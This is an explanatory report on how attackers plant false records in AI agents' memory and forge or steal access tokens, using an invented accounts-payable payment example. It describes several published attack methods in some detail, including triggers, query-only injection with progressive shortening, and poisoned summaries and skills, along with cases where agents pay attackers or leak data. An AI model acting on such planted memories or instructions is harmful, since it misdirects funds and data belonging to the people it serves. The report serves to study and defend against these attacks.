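# Memory injection and token forgery: how attackers make a compromised AI agent's actions look legitimate

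## What do memory and access tokens do for an AI agent, and when does an action count as legitimate?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading inputs, calling software tools and acting for a user or an organisation. Much of what it does depends on its memory, the records of earlier work that it uses in later decisions. It also has access tokens, digital credentials that services such as banks and mail providers accept as proof of identity or permission, and these determine much of what other systems let it do.

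Attackers can target an agent's memory or its access tokens. Memory injection, which many papers call memory poisoning, means causing an agent to store content that the attacker chose. Token forgery means making a token that a service accepts even though the proper issuer never issued it, and token theft means using a genuine token taken from its rightful holder. A perimeter intrusion, the more familiar kind of attack, comes from outside and must get past a network, malware or login defence. A planted record or a forged or stolen token lets a harmful request arrive by the ordinary route, where it may pass the ordinary checks, depending on what they examine.

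### How an agent acts

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, distinguishes agents from traditional software by when their actions are decided. A model chooses an agent's actions while the agent is running, whereas traditional software follows rules that a programmer fixed in advance.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses tools. A host program gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a structured call that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host runs the call and shows the model the result, which may change what the model writes next. This repeats until the task is done. The model only produces text, and the host turns that text into actions such as sending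 an email or making a bank transfer. The paper cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. These tools were created between November 2024 and February 2026.

In this invented example, a manufacturing firm uses an AI agent for accounts payable. The finance manager has given it a standing instruction to pay invoices that match an order. The agent reads the invoices mailbox, keeps each supplier's bank details in memory, and may pay any invoice up to £10,000 without asking anyone. A policy enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action, sits between the agent and the bank. It blocks any payment above the limit until a person approves it. One morning a packaging supplier emails an invoice for £7,400. The model reads the email, looks up the supplier's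 account number in memory and writes a call to the payment tool. The host attaches an access token and sends the request, and the bank pays. No person reviews the payment, as the firm intended.

The mailbox in this example is a tool, but anyone with the address can also use it to put text in front of the model. Surapani and colleagues make the same point using an inbox. If the agent follows an order in an email from someone not entitled to instruct it, that is prompt injection, which means treating text in the input as an instruction although nobody with that right wrote it. If the agent had no memory, the injected text would mostly stop affecting it when the session ended.

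### The life of a memory record

Persistent memory is the set of records that an agent keeps after a session ends and can load into later sessions. It differs from the model's context, which is the text that the model can process at a given moment. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that a larger context is not a memory, because nothing in it automatically carries over to the next session. Their survey, most of whose authors work at the memory-software company MemTensor, divides the life of a record into phases, four of which matter for a single agent.

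The agent or its host first writes the record. A user may ask for this directly ("remember that this supplier wants payment within 14 days"), but more often a summariser condenses a conversation, or the agent notes something it saw on a web page or in a file. Another agent may also pass the record along. For Lin and colleagues, the main security question at this point is whether the system authenticates the source or lets outside content enter memory as if the user had endorsed it.

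Next the system stores the record. Software indexes the entry, may compress it or merge it with others, and eventually discards some entries to make room. The wording can change in the process. Even without an attacker, a summariser working as intended can turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. In the accounts-payable case, "we may be moving banks in the spring" could become "supplier has changed banks". Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes put the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes reduced the agents' reliance on the claim.

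Weeks later, a new task arrives and the system retrieves records that look relevant. It does this by matching keywords, following links in a graph of related facts, or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The host then places the records in the model's context, where they influence the plan, the choice of tool and the arguments of the tool call.

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, this morning's email and a record from last month as one sequence of text. The host can label each part, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but the labels are also text and the weighting is learned behavior. The model cannot verify on its own whether the account number in a record came from the finance manager or from a stranger's email. Software outside the model would have to keep and check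 provenance, a reliable record of where a piece of information came from and who vouched for it.

Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls agent memory "a persistent retrieval and instruction layer" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. He worries that an attacker can change what the model later treats as legitimate context. He adds that companies tend to assume a record is accurate because it is permanent. For example, a supplier's bank details that have been in the system for a year look settled whether or not anyone ever confirmed them.

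### What an access token is

"Token" has three unrelated meanings in this area. In language modeling, it is a word or word fragment that a model reads or writes. In cryptocurrency, it is a transferable unit recorded on a blockchain. In security, it is a credential, and token forgery concerns only credentials.

Most credentials of this kind follow OAuth, a standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a storage site. Before OAuth, she had to give the printing service her password. The service then had access to everything in the account, and she could shut it out only by changing the password, which also cut off every other service that used it. With OAuth, she logs in to a separate server that the storage site trusts, and that server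 gives the printing service its own token.

The successor version, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), was still a draft in September 2026. It keeps the same four roles, which map fairly well onto the accounts-payable agent. The firm, represented by its finance manager, owns the account. The agent is the client, the program that asks for access and then holds the token. The bank's authorisation server is the issuer, and its payment service is the resource server. The manager approves the arrangement once, then the issuer authenticates the agent and issues a token. The agent presents the token with every payment, and the payment service validates it and serves the request.

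A token's scope limits what the holder may do, and its expiry limits for how long. The issuer decides what scopes exist, and one might let the holder read a mailbox but not send from it. A short lifetime reduces the damage from a leak. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that access tokens generally last no more than an hour. An agent that works all day would then have to go back to the manager every hour, so the issuer may also provide a longer-lived refresh token. The agent sends the refresh token only to the issuer, never to the payment service, in exchange for a new access token.

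The payment service can check a token by looking it up with the issuer, or by verifying the issuer's digital signature on details contained in the token itself. The second method is fast and suits large systems, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that it makes tokens harder to revoke before they expire. In OAuth, the issuer considers its policies when it creates the token. If the token spells out the access that the issuer authorised, Hardt and colleagues write, the service "only needs to validate the access token". This is reasonable for a conventional program but leaves a gap for an agent, because between the issue of the token and its use the model may have read emails that could change what it does.

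Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, much like a concert ticket with no name on it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the companion standard on bearer tokens, defines them as tokens whose holder need not prove possession of a cryptographic key. A sender-constrained token, by contrast, works only with a key held by the party it was issued to. Hardt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens in the new draft but do not require them.

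*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for an agent to act for a user. Under impersonation, the agent receives some of the user's rights and is indistinguishable from the user wherever those rights apply, so the bank's records would show that the finance manager made the payment. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the manager and the agent acting for her. South reports that agents today often act indistinguishably from their users, and argues that delegation should replace this because it is otherwise hard to tell afterwards who did what. With delegation, the bank could see that software sent the request, but not why.

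### Three questions about an action

When a request to pay £7,400 reaches the bank, three questions apply: is the credential genuine (genuineness), does it permit this action (permission), and did the action arise from what the rightful user wanted (intent)? An action is fully legitimate only if the answer to all three is yes.

Existing standards handle genuineness and permission in detail. Jones and Hardt define three error codes. One, invalid_token, covers a token that is expired, revoked or otherwise invalid. Another, insufficient_scope, covers a request that needs more privileges than the token provides. The third covers malformed requests. None covers a well-formed request, with a valid token of sufficient scope, that the user never wanted. It is hard to see how one could, since a payment service has no access to the conversation, emails or memory that led to the request.

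This mattered less when people took actions themselves. South observes that a click or a submitted form is a clear and auditable sign of intent, whereas an agent may have to infer what its user wants from a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread. Surapani and colleagues would therefore judge each tool call by both who passed authority to whom and where the content that prompted the call came from. The checks now in common use rely mainly on the chain of authority. Surapani and colleagues' review of 89 sources found few documented deployments in which every consequential action could be traced to a person, kept within what that person had delegated, and contested afterwards. The review covers the literature rather than surveying working systems, but its finding fits the way the standards are written.

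In a forgery, the bank accepts as genuine a token that the real issuer never issued. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, this usually happens because the attacker has obtained the key that signs real tokens. Checking the token's permissions then offers little protection, because an attacker who writes the token can also choose its scope.

A stolen token, unlike a forged one, is genuine and does permit the payment, but someone other than the agent is using it. The bank can't tell the thief from the agent by checking a bearer token alone, whereas a copy of a sender-constrained token should fail without the associated key.

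Memory injection can lead an agent to make a payment that its token and permissions allow but nobody at the firm intended. Suppose an attacker gets the packaging supplier's record changed to show the attacker's account number. The supplier then sends a real invoice for £7,400, for goods the firm ordered, and the agent pays the account on record. The bank and the policy enforcement point both allow the payment because the agent presented its own token, the scope covers payments and the amount is under the limit. A sender-constrained token makes no difference, because the rightful holder is using it. The attacker does have to stay within the agent's authority. A £50,000 payment would exceed the limit, and a person would see it.

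Security engineers have long called a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with genuine authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant, in which the agent treats untrusted content from a tool as if it had the human user's authority. Memory injection also fits the description, except that the agent acts some time after it is tricked.

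A payment that the finance manager did not want is not proof of an attack. The summariser that turned "may be moving banks" into a fact could also cause a payment to the wrong account, with the same valid token and the same clean log. Intent is also hard to establish afterwards, because the manager gave the agent a general instruction and never considered this particular payment. A reviewer has to use the order, the invoice and the supplier's bank details to infer whether she wanted it. If the reviewer takes the bank details from the agent's own memory, the payment will match them even if they are wrong.

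## How does an attacker get a false record into an agent's memory?

To redirect the packaging supplier's £7,400, an attacker has to change the bank details that the accounts-payable agent remembers. How hard this is depends mostly on what the attacker can reach. Anyone with write access to the memory database can add a record. An outsider who can only talk to the agent must get the agent to write the record. An outsider who can't talk to the agent must leave text where it will read it, for example in an invoice or on a web page. Since 2024 researchers have tested attacks that require less and less access.

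Their percentages are easy to misread because each team defines its own terms. "Injection success" normally means the share of attempts in which the agent stored the false record, and "attack success" means the share of test cases in which the agent later behaved as the attacker wanted. But one team uses "attack success" for storage alone.

### Writing to the memory directly

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed AgentPoison, an early attack on agent memory, for an attacker who can add a few records to the database. They argue that such access is realistic when an outside company hosts the memory or the agent draws on a source that strangers can edit, such as Wikipedia.

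An attacker who can write to an agent's memory still needs the agent to retrieve a handful of false records, among thousands of others, only at the right moment. AgentPoison does this with a trigger, a short phrase that appears both in the false records and in a later request. A search program finds a phrase that makes the embeddings of any texts containing it cluster tightly together, far from those of ordinary requests. It also selects for phrases that push the model towards the harmful action and read fairly naturally. A request containing the trigger then retrieves the false records, while other requests retrieve genuine ones and the agent works normally.

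Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital-records agent, running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They added 20 false records to the driving agent's memory of about 23,000, 4 to the question-answering agent's 10,000 passages and 2 to the hospital agent's 700 records. On average, the agents retrieved only false records in 81.2% of test cases, and the attack ended in harm, such as a collision, in 62.6%. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%.

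These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The attacker also needed write access, a copy of the embedding model (although triggers often worked on other embedding models), and a way to get the trigger into the victim's request.

### Asking the agent ordinary questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker does not need write access to an agent's memory. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker only needs to ask the agent questions and see its answers. The attack assumes that the agent keeps records from all its users in a shared memory and draws on them to help each one. Each record holds a past question and the reasoning steps the agent took to answer it. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the few most similar records, and the model uses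 them as worked examples.

In the paper's main illustration, a hospital agent looks up patient data. The attacker wants anyone who asks about patient A to receive patient B's data, so that A might take B's prescription. The ideal false record pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning that looks up B. But an agent would not normally write such a record, and the unexplained jump from A to B would make it a poor example to imitate. Dong and colleagues therefore begin the reasoning with bridging steps, statements that connect the two patients. Here the bridging step is a claim that the hospital now keeps A's data under B's number.

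The attacker has to get the agent to write that claim itself. He asks a normal question about A and adds a note saying that A's data have moved and that the agent should look under B. Dong and colleagues call this note the indication prompt. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B and stores the exchange. But the stored question includes the note, and a clinician's question about A won't, so the two questions are less similar and the agent is less likely to retrieve the record.

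The attacker then removes the note through progressive shortening, asking the question again with the last piece of the note cut. The agent now finds the earlier false record among its examples, so it produces the bridging step with less prompting, and it stores this exchange as well. The attacker repeats the cut, four times in all for patient numbers and five in the other tasks, until only a plain question about A is left. The agent stores that question with reasoning about B. When a clinician later asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and follows its example.

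Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three agents and four datasets, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A medical agent worked with two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The attacker swapped patients in the first and medications in the second. A shopping agent chose from 1.18 million real products, and the attacker steered requests for one item towards another. A third agent answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the attacker shifted its answer whenever a certain term appeared. For each of six combinations of agent, dataset and model, they used nine victim-target pairs, such as patient A and patient B. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions at random with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then asked new questions that mentioned the victim term.

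They counted an injection as successful if the agent produced the false reasoning in response to the attacker's question, and an attack as successful if the false reasoning appeared in response to a test question. The averages were 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack. Injection success varied little between combinations, from 95.6% to 100%. Attack success varied much more:

- 57.0% for swapped patients in MIMIC-III
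- 68.9% for exam questions, with either model
- 77.4% for shopping on GPT-4, and 98.9% on GPT-4o
- 90.0% for swapped medications in eICU

Individual pairs ranged from 30% to 100%. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, except that the exam agent lost 10 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on users sharing a memory. Dong and colleagues point to several research agents that pool their users' records. They add that where each user has a separate memory, an attacker could hijack an account, but that is a different attack with its own obstacles. Some workplace products now use shared memory. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent that serves everyone in a Slack channel and accumulates memory of what they discuss.

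The agents' memories also started empty or nearly empty. Dong and colleagues tested whether more innocent questions would weaken the attack, using three pairs per dataset. When they raised the number of innocent questions from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and it barely fell in shopping. They suspect that MIMIC-III questions are so short and similar that the agent often retrieves a genuine record about another patient.

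Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, call MINJA's test conditions idealised. They repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent whose memory already held six honest records, two of them about the victim. Compared with an empty memory, attack success fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Doubling the attacker's questions from two to four made little difference. Letting the agent retrieve ten records instead of three raised attack success to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama, though ten records were probably most of the memory.

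This may be largely because the innocent questions in MINJA's main test, unlike those in the other experiment, never mentioned the victim, so no honest record about patient A competed with the false ones. If such competition matters, an agent that has paid a supplier correctly for years would be harder to mislead about that supplier than about a new one. But Sunil and colleagues' evidence for this is thin. They used a single victim-target pair and small, older models, and their agent judged similarity by counting the letters that differ between two texts, which is much cruder than comparing embeddings.

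A defender who knows what to look for can spot MINJA's attack questions. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o read each question and flag malicious ones. When they gave it an instruction written for the medical agent that described the trick of moving one patient's data under another, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III and 130 of 135 on eICU. With the same instruction, it caught none in the shopping or exam tasks. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 in the shopping task and 29 of 90 in the exam task, with few false alarms. On MIMIC-III, that general instruction led it to catch 123 of 135 but also flag 34 of 50 innocent questions, which would make the agent nearly unusable.

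Dong and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is fundamentally limited, but their eICU result is less discouraging. The general instruction caught 121 of 135 attack questions there and raised only 3 false alarms in 50. They do not report false alarms for the instruction written for the medical agent, so it is unclear how well that instruction would work in practice.

*InjecMEM* (2026) describes a later attack that needs only one interaction. The injected text combines an anchor, which makes the agent likely to retrieve the text, with a command that the researchers trained to keep working in long and varied contexts.

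### Leaving text where the agent will read it

A stranger can try to plant a false record in the accounts-payable agent's memory by sending an invoice. If text in the invoice gets into memory, the attacker needs neither an account nor a shared memory. MINJA wouldn't work here because it requires the attacker to question the agent, which responds only to the finance manager.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Huawei Canada, identifies four channels through which agents write to memory and six classes of attack that use them. Its threat model rules out shared memory and lets the attacker control only outside material such as emails, web pages and files.

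In an explicit instruction-executed write, the agent follows an instruction in its input to remember a fact, without further reasoning. In explicit command insertion, the attacker places this instruction in a web page or email. In conditional command insertion, the instruction takes effect only when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes", so that saving the record looks like a response to the user.

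In a system prompt-driven write, the agent follows its developer's standing policy to save whatever seems relevant or important, so the attacker doesn't have to tell it to save anything. In policy-conformant fact injection, the attacker presents a false statement as ordinary knowledge. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that describes re-entering one's password on a certain website as standard procedure. In false precedent insertion, the attacker writes up a task that never took place, in the format the agent uses for its own experience, and the agent later copies the supposedly successful method.

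An agent makes a compaction-driven write when its context fills up or a session ends and it condenses what happened into a summary. In salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker repeats a false claim in several places, sometimes in different words, because the summariser treats repetition as a sign of importance. The attacker can also make the material long enough to force a summary while the claim is still in the context.

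Some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, or skill. Dash and colleagues call this an experience-to-procedure write. In skill-procedure insertion, an attacker adds a harmful step to the task so that it becomes part of the skill. The problem may get worse over time, because an agent that revises its skills after each use treats every step that ran without an error as sound and may build later steps around the harmful one.

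Dash and colleagues turned these classes into MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on the agents OpenClaw and Hermes. Their "attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the agent stored the false instruction or a paraphrase of it. Among cases in which storage succeeded, they also report how often the agent's response to a related request in a new session reflected the stored instruction. The last two columns show the product of these two rates, which is the share of all attempts that both entered memory and later affected the agent.

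| Attack class | Stored, OpenClaw | Stored, Hermes | Stored and followed, OpenClaw | Stored and followed, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | 18.3% | 42.7% | 8.1% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command insertion | 67.9% | 76.0% | 9.4% | 70.5% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | 45.1% | 85.2% | 5.1% | 59.5% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | 8.3% | 64.5% | 0.5% | 27.2% |
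| False precedent insertion | 31.7% | 73.3% | 3.7% | 26.0% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | does not apply | 58.3% | does not apply | 36.0% |

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the large gap between them comes from their memory designs. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and summarises sooner. It also loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw consults its memory only when it decides to search it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent on long tasks also make its memory easier to poison.

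Testing only one model is also a weakness, since another might store more or less. For email, Slack and web browsing, the test gave the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it with a tool. Text in a real inbox might not have that label.

Some attacks through outside content need conditions that real systems are unlikely to provide. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack that works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would prevent this.

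Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden in Memory* that an attacker can plant a false record with a single document, an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The user gives the assistant a document, web page or code repository containing hidden instructions, which cause the assistant to store a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or for uploading exported files to a certain address. The attack need not have any visible effect until a later conversation makes the false fact relevant.

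The researchers used two language models to search for wording that would work in any document and for any false fact. Over many rounds, one model proposed templates and the other studied the failures and suggested improvements. A model could also rephrase the false fact to resemble the user's likely future requests, so that the memory system would be more likely to retrieve it. This effort mattered a great deal for some models. A simpler attack, which hid the false fact in a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to store it in only 4.2% of conversational cases, compared with 79.0% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

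Pulipaka and colleagues measured storage, retrieval and later behavior separately. To test storage, they used 700 pairs of a document and a false fact, 500 aimed at conversation (such as the user's supposed beliefs or preferences) and 200 aimed at actions such as tool use. To test the later stages, they placed false memories directly among honest ones and opened a new session without the original document. The table shows storage when the model decides what to save. The last two columns cover action cases in which the new request was related to the false memory, and the final column counts only those in which the system had retrieved that memory.

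| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, action | Retrieved, action | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

In conversation, the system retrieved the false memory for 90% to 95% of related requests, and the models then acted on it in 42% to 85% of cases. The system retrieved it for at most 8% of unrelated requests in conversation and 18% in action cases, and the models seldom acted on it even then. A false record about the packaging supplier would probably have no effect until the agent handled one of that supplier's invoices.

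An attack works only if every stage succeeds. Pulipaka and colleagues combine the stages for related requests and estimate overall success at 41.0% to 73.9% in conversation, depending on the model, and at 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. The much higher headline figure of 99.8% covers only storage, for one model, in conversational cases.

The software around the model also affects whether a false fact is stored. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored the false fact in 75.0% of conversational cases and 46.5% of action cases. Its storage rate also fell when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted most action cases under more permissive setups, which suggests that its training accounts for part of the difference.

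Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. They chose only attacks that had already succeeded, so an average attempt would presumably fail more often.

### Getting past a memory that keeps only selected facts

Many memory systems store only the facts that seem worth keeping, and reword them. Wang and colleagues tested older attacks on three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, each holding 2,000 honest records. AgentPoison, which they adapted to work through conversation, succeeded in 0% to 31% of test cases, depending on the system and the agent's field. MINJA succeeded in 1% to 26%.

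Selection harms these attacks in several ways. AgentPoison's trigger is unrelated to the rest of the false record, so the extractor may drop it as noise or save it as a separate fact. A summariser may also reword the trigger, so a later request containing the original phrase no longer matches. MINJA relies on a chain of reasoning, which the extractor may cut short or split into unconnected pieces. These failures follow from how the attacks work, but Wang and colleagues made the comparison to show the advantage of their own attack. By default, they also gave each method only one false record, whereas MINJA normally plants many.

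Their own attack, MemPoison (a different paper from July 2026 has the same name), also uses a trigger but adapts it to the extractor. The attacker writes the trigger and the false content as one statement in which each part depends on the other, so the extractor tends to keep them together. The trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because summarisers usually copy names exactly. The attacker then adjusts the words so that texts containing the trigger cluster together and away from genuine records, much as in AgentPoison.

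MemPoison succeeded in 77% to 95% of test cases across the three systems, using one false record from one exchange. Wang and colleagues then removed its components one at a time on a personal assistant that used Mem0, where the full attack had succeeded in 95% of cases. The attack never succeeded without the linking statement. It succeeded in 68% of cases without the resemblance to a name, and in 54% without the clustering objective. The attack still succeeded in at least 90% of cases after 40 rounds of innocent conversation, during which the system merged, updated or forgot records.

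These rates apply only to later requests that contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide it in a document the victim will ask the agent to summarise, or choose a phrase the victim is likely to use anyway. Sleeper attacks like those Pulipaka and colleagues studied need no trigger, because any request on the right subject may bring up the false memory.

Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes through its normal chat interface, presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded in every test on Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, in 71% of tests on GPT-5.4 and in 12% on Claude Opus 4.6. In another experiment, separate memory software saved the records and Claude Opus 4.6 only used the retrieved records to answer. The attack then succeeded in 88% of tests. Wang and colleagues infer that the model's safety training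 helps more when the model decides what to save than when it uses records already saved. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored few of the false memories about actions but acted on 60% of those that the system retrieved for related requests. A firm that uses separate software to write memories may therefore lose some of the protection a careful model would provide.

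### Combining records that look harmless

In the attacks described so far, each false record contains the whole deception, so a filter or a human reviewer could catch it by examining that record alone. A record that openly redirects payments is effective but easy to notice, and making it vague enough to escape notice may also stop it from working. *MemIncept*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes spreading the deception over several records.

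In the accounts-payable example, the attacker might write one note that a larger group has bought the packaging supplier, another that the group collects payments for all its companies, and a third with the group's account number. A supplier could truthfully write any of these. An agent that retrieves all three when an invoice arrives may conclude that it should pay the new account, although none of the notes contains that instruction.

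The MemIncept attack produces such a set using two searches. A forward search looks for ordinary-looking queries that together lead the agent to the attacker's chosen outcome. A backward search keeps those queries close in meaning to what the victim is likely to ask, so that the agent will retrieve the resulting records. According to the paper's abstract, the attack works about as well as openly malicious records and much better than a single harmless-looking record, while both automated filters and people struggle to flag it. The researchers call for defences that examine how memories interact over time as well as whether each one looks safe.

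## How does a false memory make a harmful action look authorised?

When the accounts-payable agent pays the packaging supplier, it uses an account number stored in its memory. That memory may no longer show who provided the number, so the agent treats a stranger's claim as something it already knows.

### How a record loses its origin

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that mailbox interfaces give agents an email's sender line, subject, date and body, but not the raw authentication headers, which help to show whether the message really came from the domain it names. The sender line alone is weak evidence, since whoever writes the email fills it in.

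Once the agent has saved a note about the email, the only information left may be "packaging supplier has changed banks" and a new account number. The agent could also record the sender's address and the date, but it doesn't have to unless the memory system requires them.

When the agent retrieves the note weeks later, the original email is no longer in the context, and the note looks like all the others. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack to exploit this by rewarding false notes that matched the format and tone of genuine entries, because an agent is more likely to act on a note that reads as settled knowledge than on one that reads as an outsider's claim.

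Some agents blur the difference between sources even when memory isn't involved. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks warns in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* that OpenClaw would treat a malicious link from an unknown Telegram sender much like a message from family.

### Facts, preferences, approvals and reasoning

What a false record misstates determines which safeguard it undermines. The table gives invented examples from the accounts-payable case.

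| False record of | Example | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The supplier has a new account number | Puts the wrong number in an otherwise correct payment |
| A preference | The finance manager likes this supplier's invoices paid on arrival | Pays sooner than the manager wanted |
| A past approval | The manager has approved the new account | Does not ask her |
| Past reasoning | The agent checked the new account last week | Does not check again |

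A false fact is enough if nobody checks changes to bank details. If the firm has told the agent to confirm every change with the manager, the attacker also needs a false approval or a false record of the check, though neither would lift the £10,000 limit.

### The payment, step by step

Suppose that on 3 March an email arrives in the invoices mailbox, apparently from the packaging supplier. The agent is checking the mailbox on a schedule and nobody is watching. The email's text leads the agent to save a new account number, which belongs to the attacker, and the agent goes on to the next email.

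On 24 March the real supplier sends a real invoice for £7,400. In a new session, the agent matches the invoice to the order, retrieves the supplier's record and pays the account it finds there.

| | 3 March: the agent stores the false record | 24 March: the agent pays the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| What the finance manager sees | Nothing, or a routine report that the agent has checked the mailbox | A payment of £7,400 for an invoice of £7,400 |
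| What the agent sees | An email about a change of bank details | A genuine invoice, a matching order and an account number from memory |
| What the bank sees | Nothing | A valid access token, a permitted amount and an account to pay |

Real invoices often print the supplier's bank details, so the agent may see the old account number next to the new one. But a record that the supplier has changed banks gives the agent a reason to prefer the new number. Firms also have good reason to trust stored details over those on an invoice, because fake invoices are a common fraud, but here the attacker has altered the stored record that was meant to protect against them.

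Some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account and might notice a mismatch. Otherwise, the supplier will probably be the first to notice, when the money doesn't arrive. If the firm then examines the session of 24 March, it will find a real invoice and an agent that followed its instructions. The attacker's email is in a session from three weeks earlier.

Researchers have built attacks that rely on this delay. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that an attacker plants with a single crafted email. The record has no effect until the user raises a sensitive topic, then it leads the agent to leak private data.

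### Agents that control cryptocurrency

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) demonstrated how to divert a payment on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it collectively managed more than $25 million at the time. In ElizaOS, a plugin separate from the model holds the wallet's private keys and signs each transaction, so an attacker can't talk the model into revealing a key. But the model still decides when the plugin sends money and to whom, so the attacker doesn't need the key.

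Patlan and colleagues began with an ordinary prompt injection. They gave an agent a wallet and an account on X, then replied to it there, asking for a small transfer. The agent made the transfer, first on a test network and then with 0.001 ETH of real currency. They then stopped the attack by changing the X plugin to wrap outside content in tags and telling the model to treat anything inside the tags as data.

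In the memory attack, an attacker wrote to the agent on Discord, putting false instructions ahead of an ordinary question. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. Later, another user asked it on X to transfer some ETH. ElizaOS shares one memory across both platforms, so the agent retrieved the stored message and sent the money to the attacker's address. Because the user had asked for a transfer, only the destination showed that it was fraudulent.

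Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench to measure such attacks more widely. The benchmark has more than 150 blockchain tasks, such as transfers and trades, and more than 500 attack cases. D'Oleire Uquillas reports in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an account of the work for Princeton's AI laboratory, that basic defences stopped most of the simple prompt injections. With memory injection, even the strongest of the four models followed the false memory more than half the time. The models included GPT-4o mini and versions of Claude and Gemini that are now old, so the difference between the two attacks' success rates is more useful today than the rates themselves.

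The tags that had worked against prompt injection had no effect on false memories. A likely reason is that the tags mark text as it arrives from outside, whereas the agent retrieves a false memory as part of its own history.

Asking the user to confirm each transaction didn't help much either. The agent asked for permission but offered the attacker's address as the default. The finance manager would have the same problem if the agent showed her "Pay £7,400 to the packaging supplier?" with an account number from its memory. She would know that the firm owed the money, but she could catch the fraud only by checking the number against a record the agent hadn't supplied. If she approved the payment, the firm would have a genuine human authorisation for it.

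The most effective defense was fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of secure behavior. D'Oleire Uquillas reports that it cut the success rate of memory injection to about 2% on simpler tasks. Patlan and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model remained useful on single-step tasks. It is unclear whether the protection would hold in longer and more varied work.

### False records of permission

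A remembered permission can do harm even if it was once genuine. In March, the manager might tell the agent to accept a supplier's new details without asking her, because she has just spoken to the supplier. If the agent keeps this as a general rule, it may accept a change in June that she knows nothing about.

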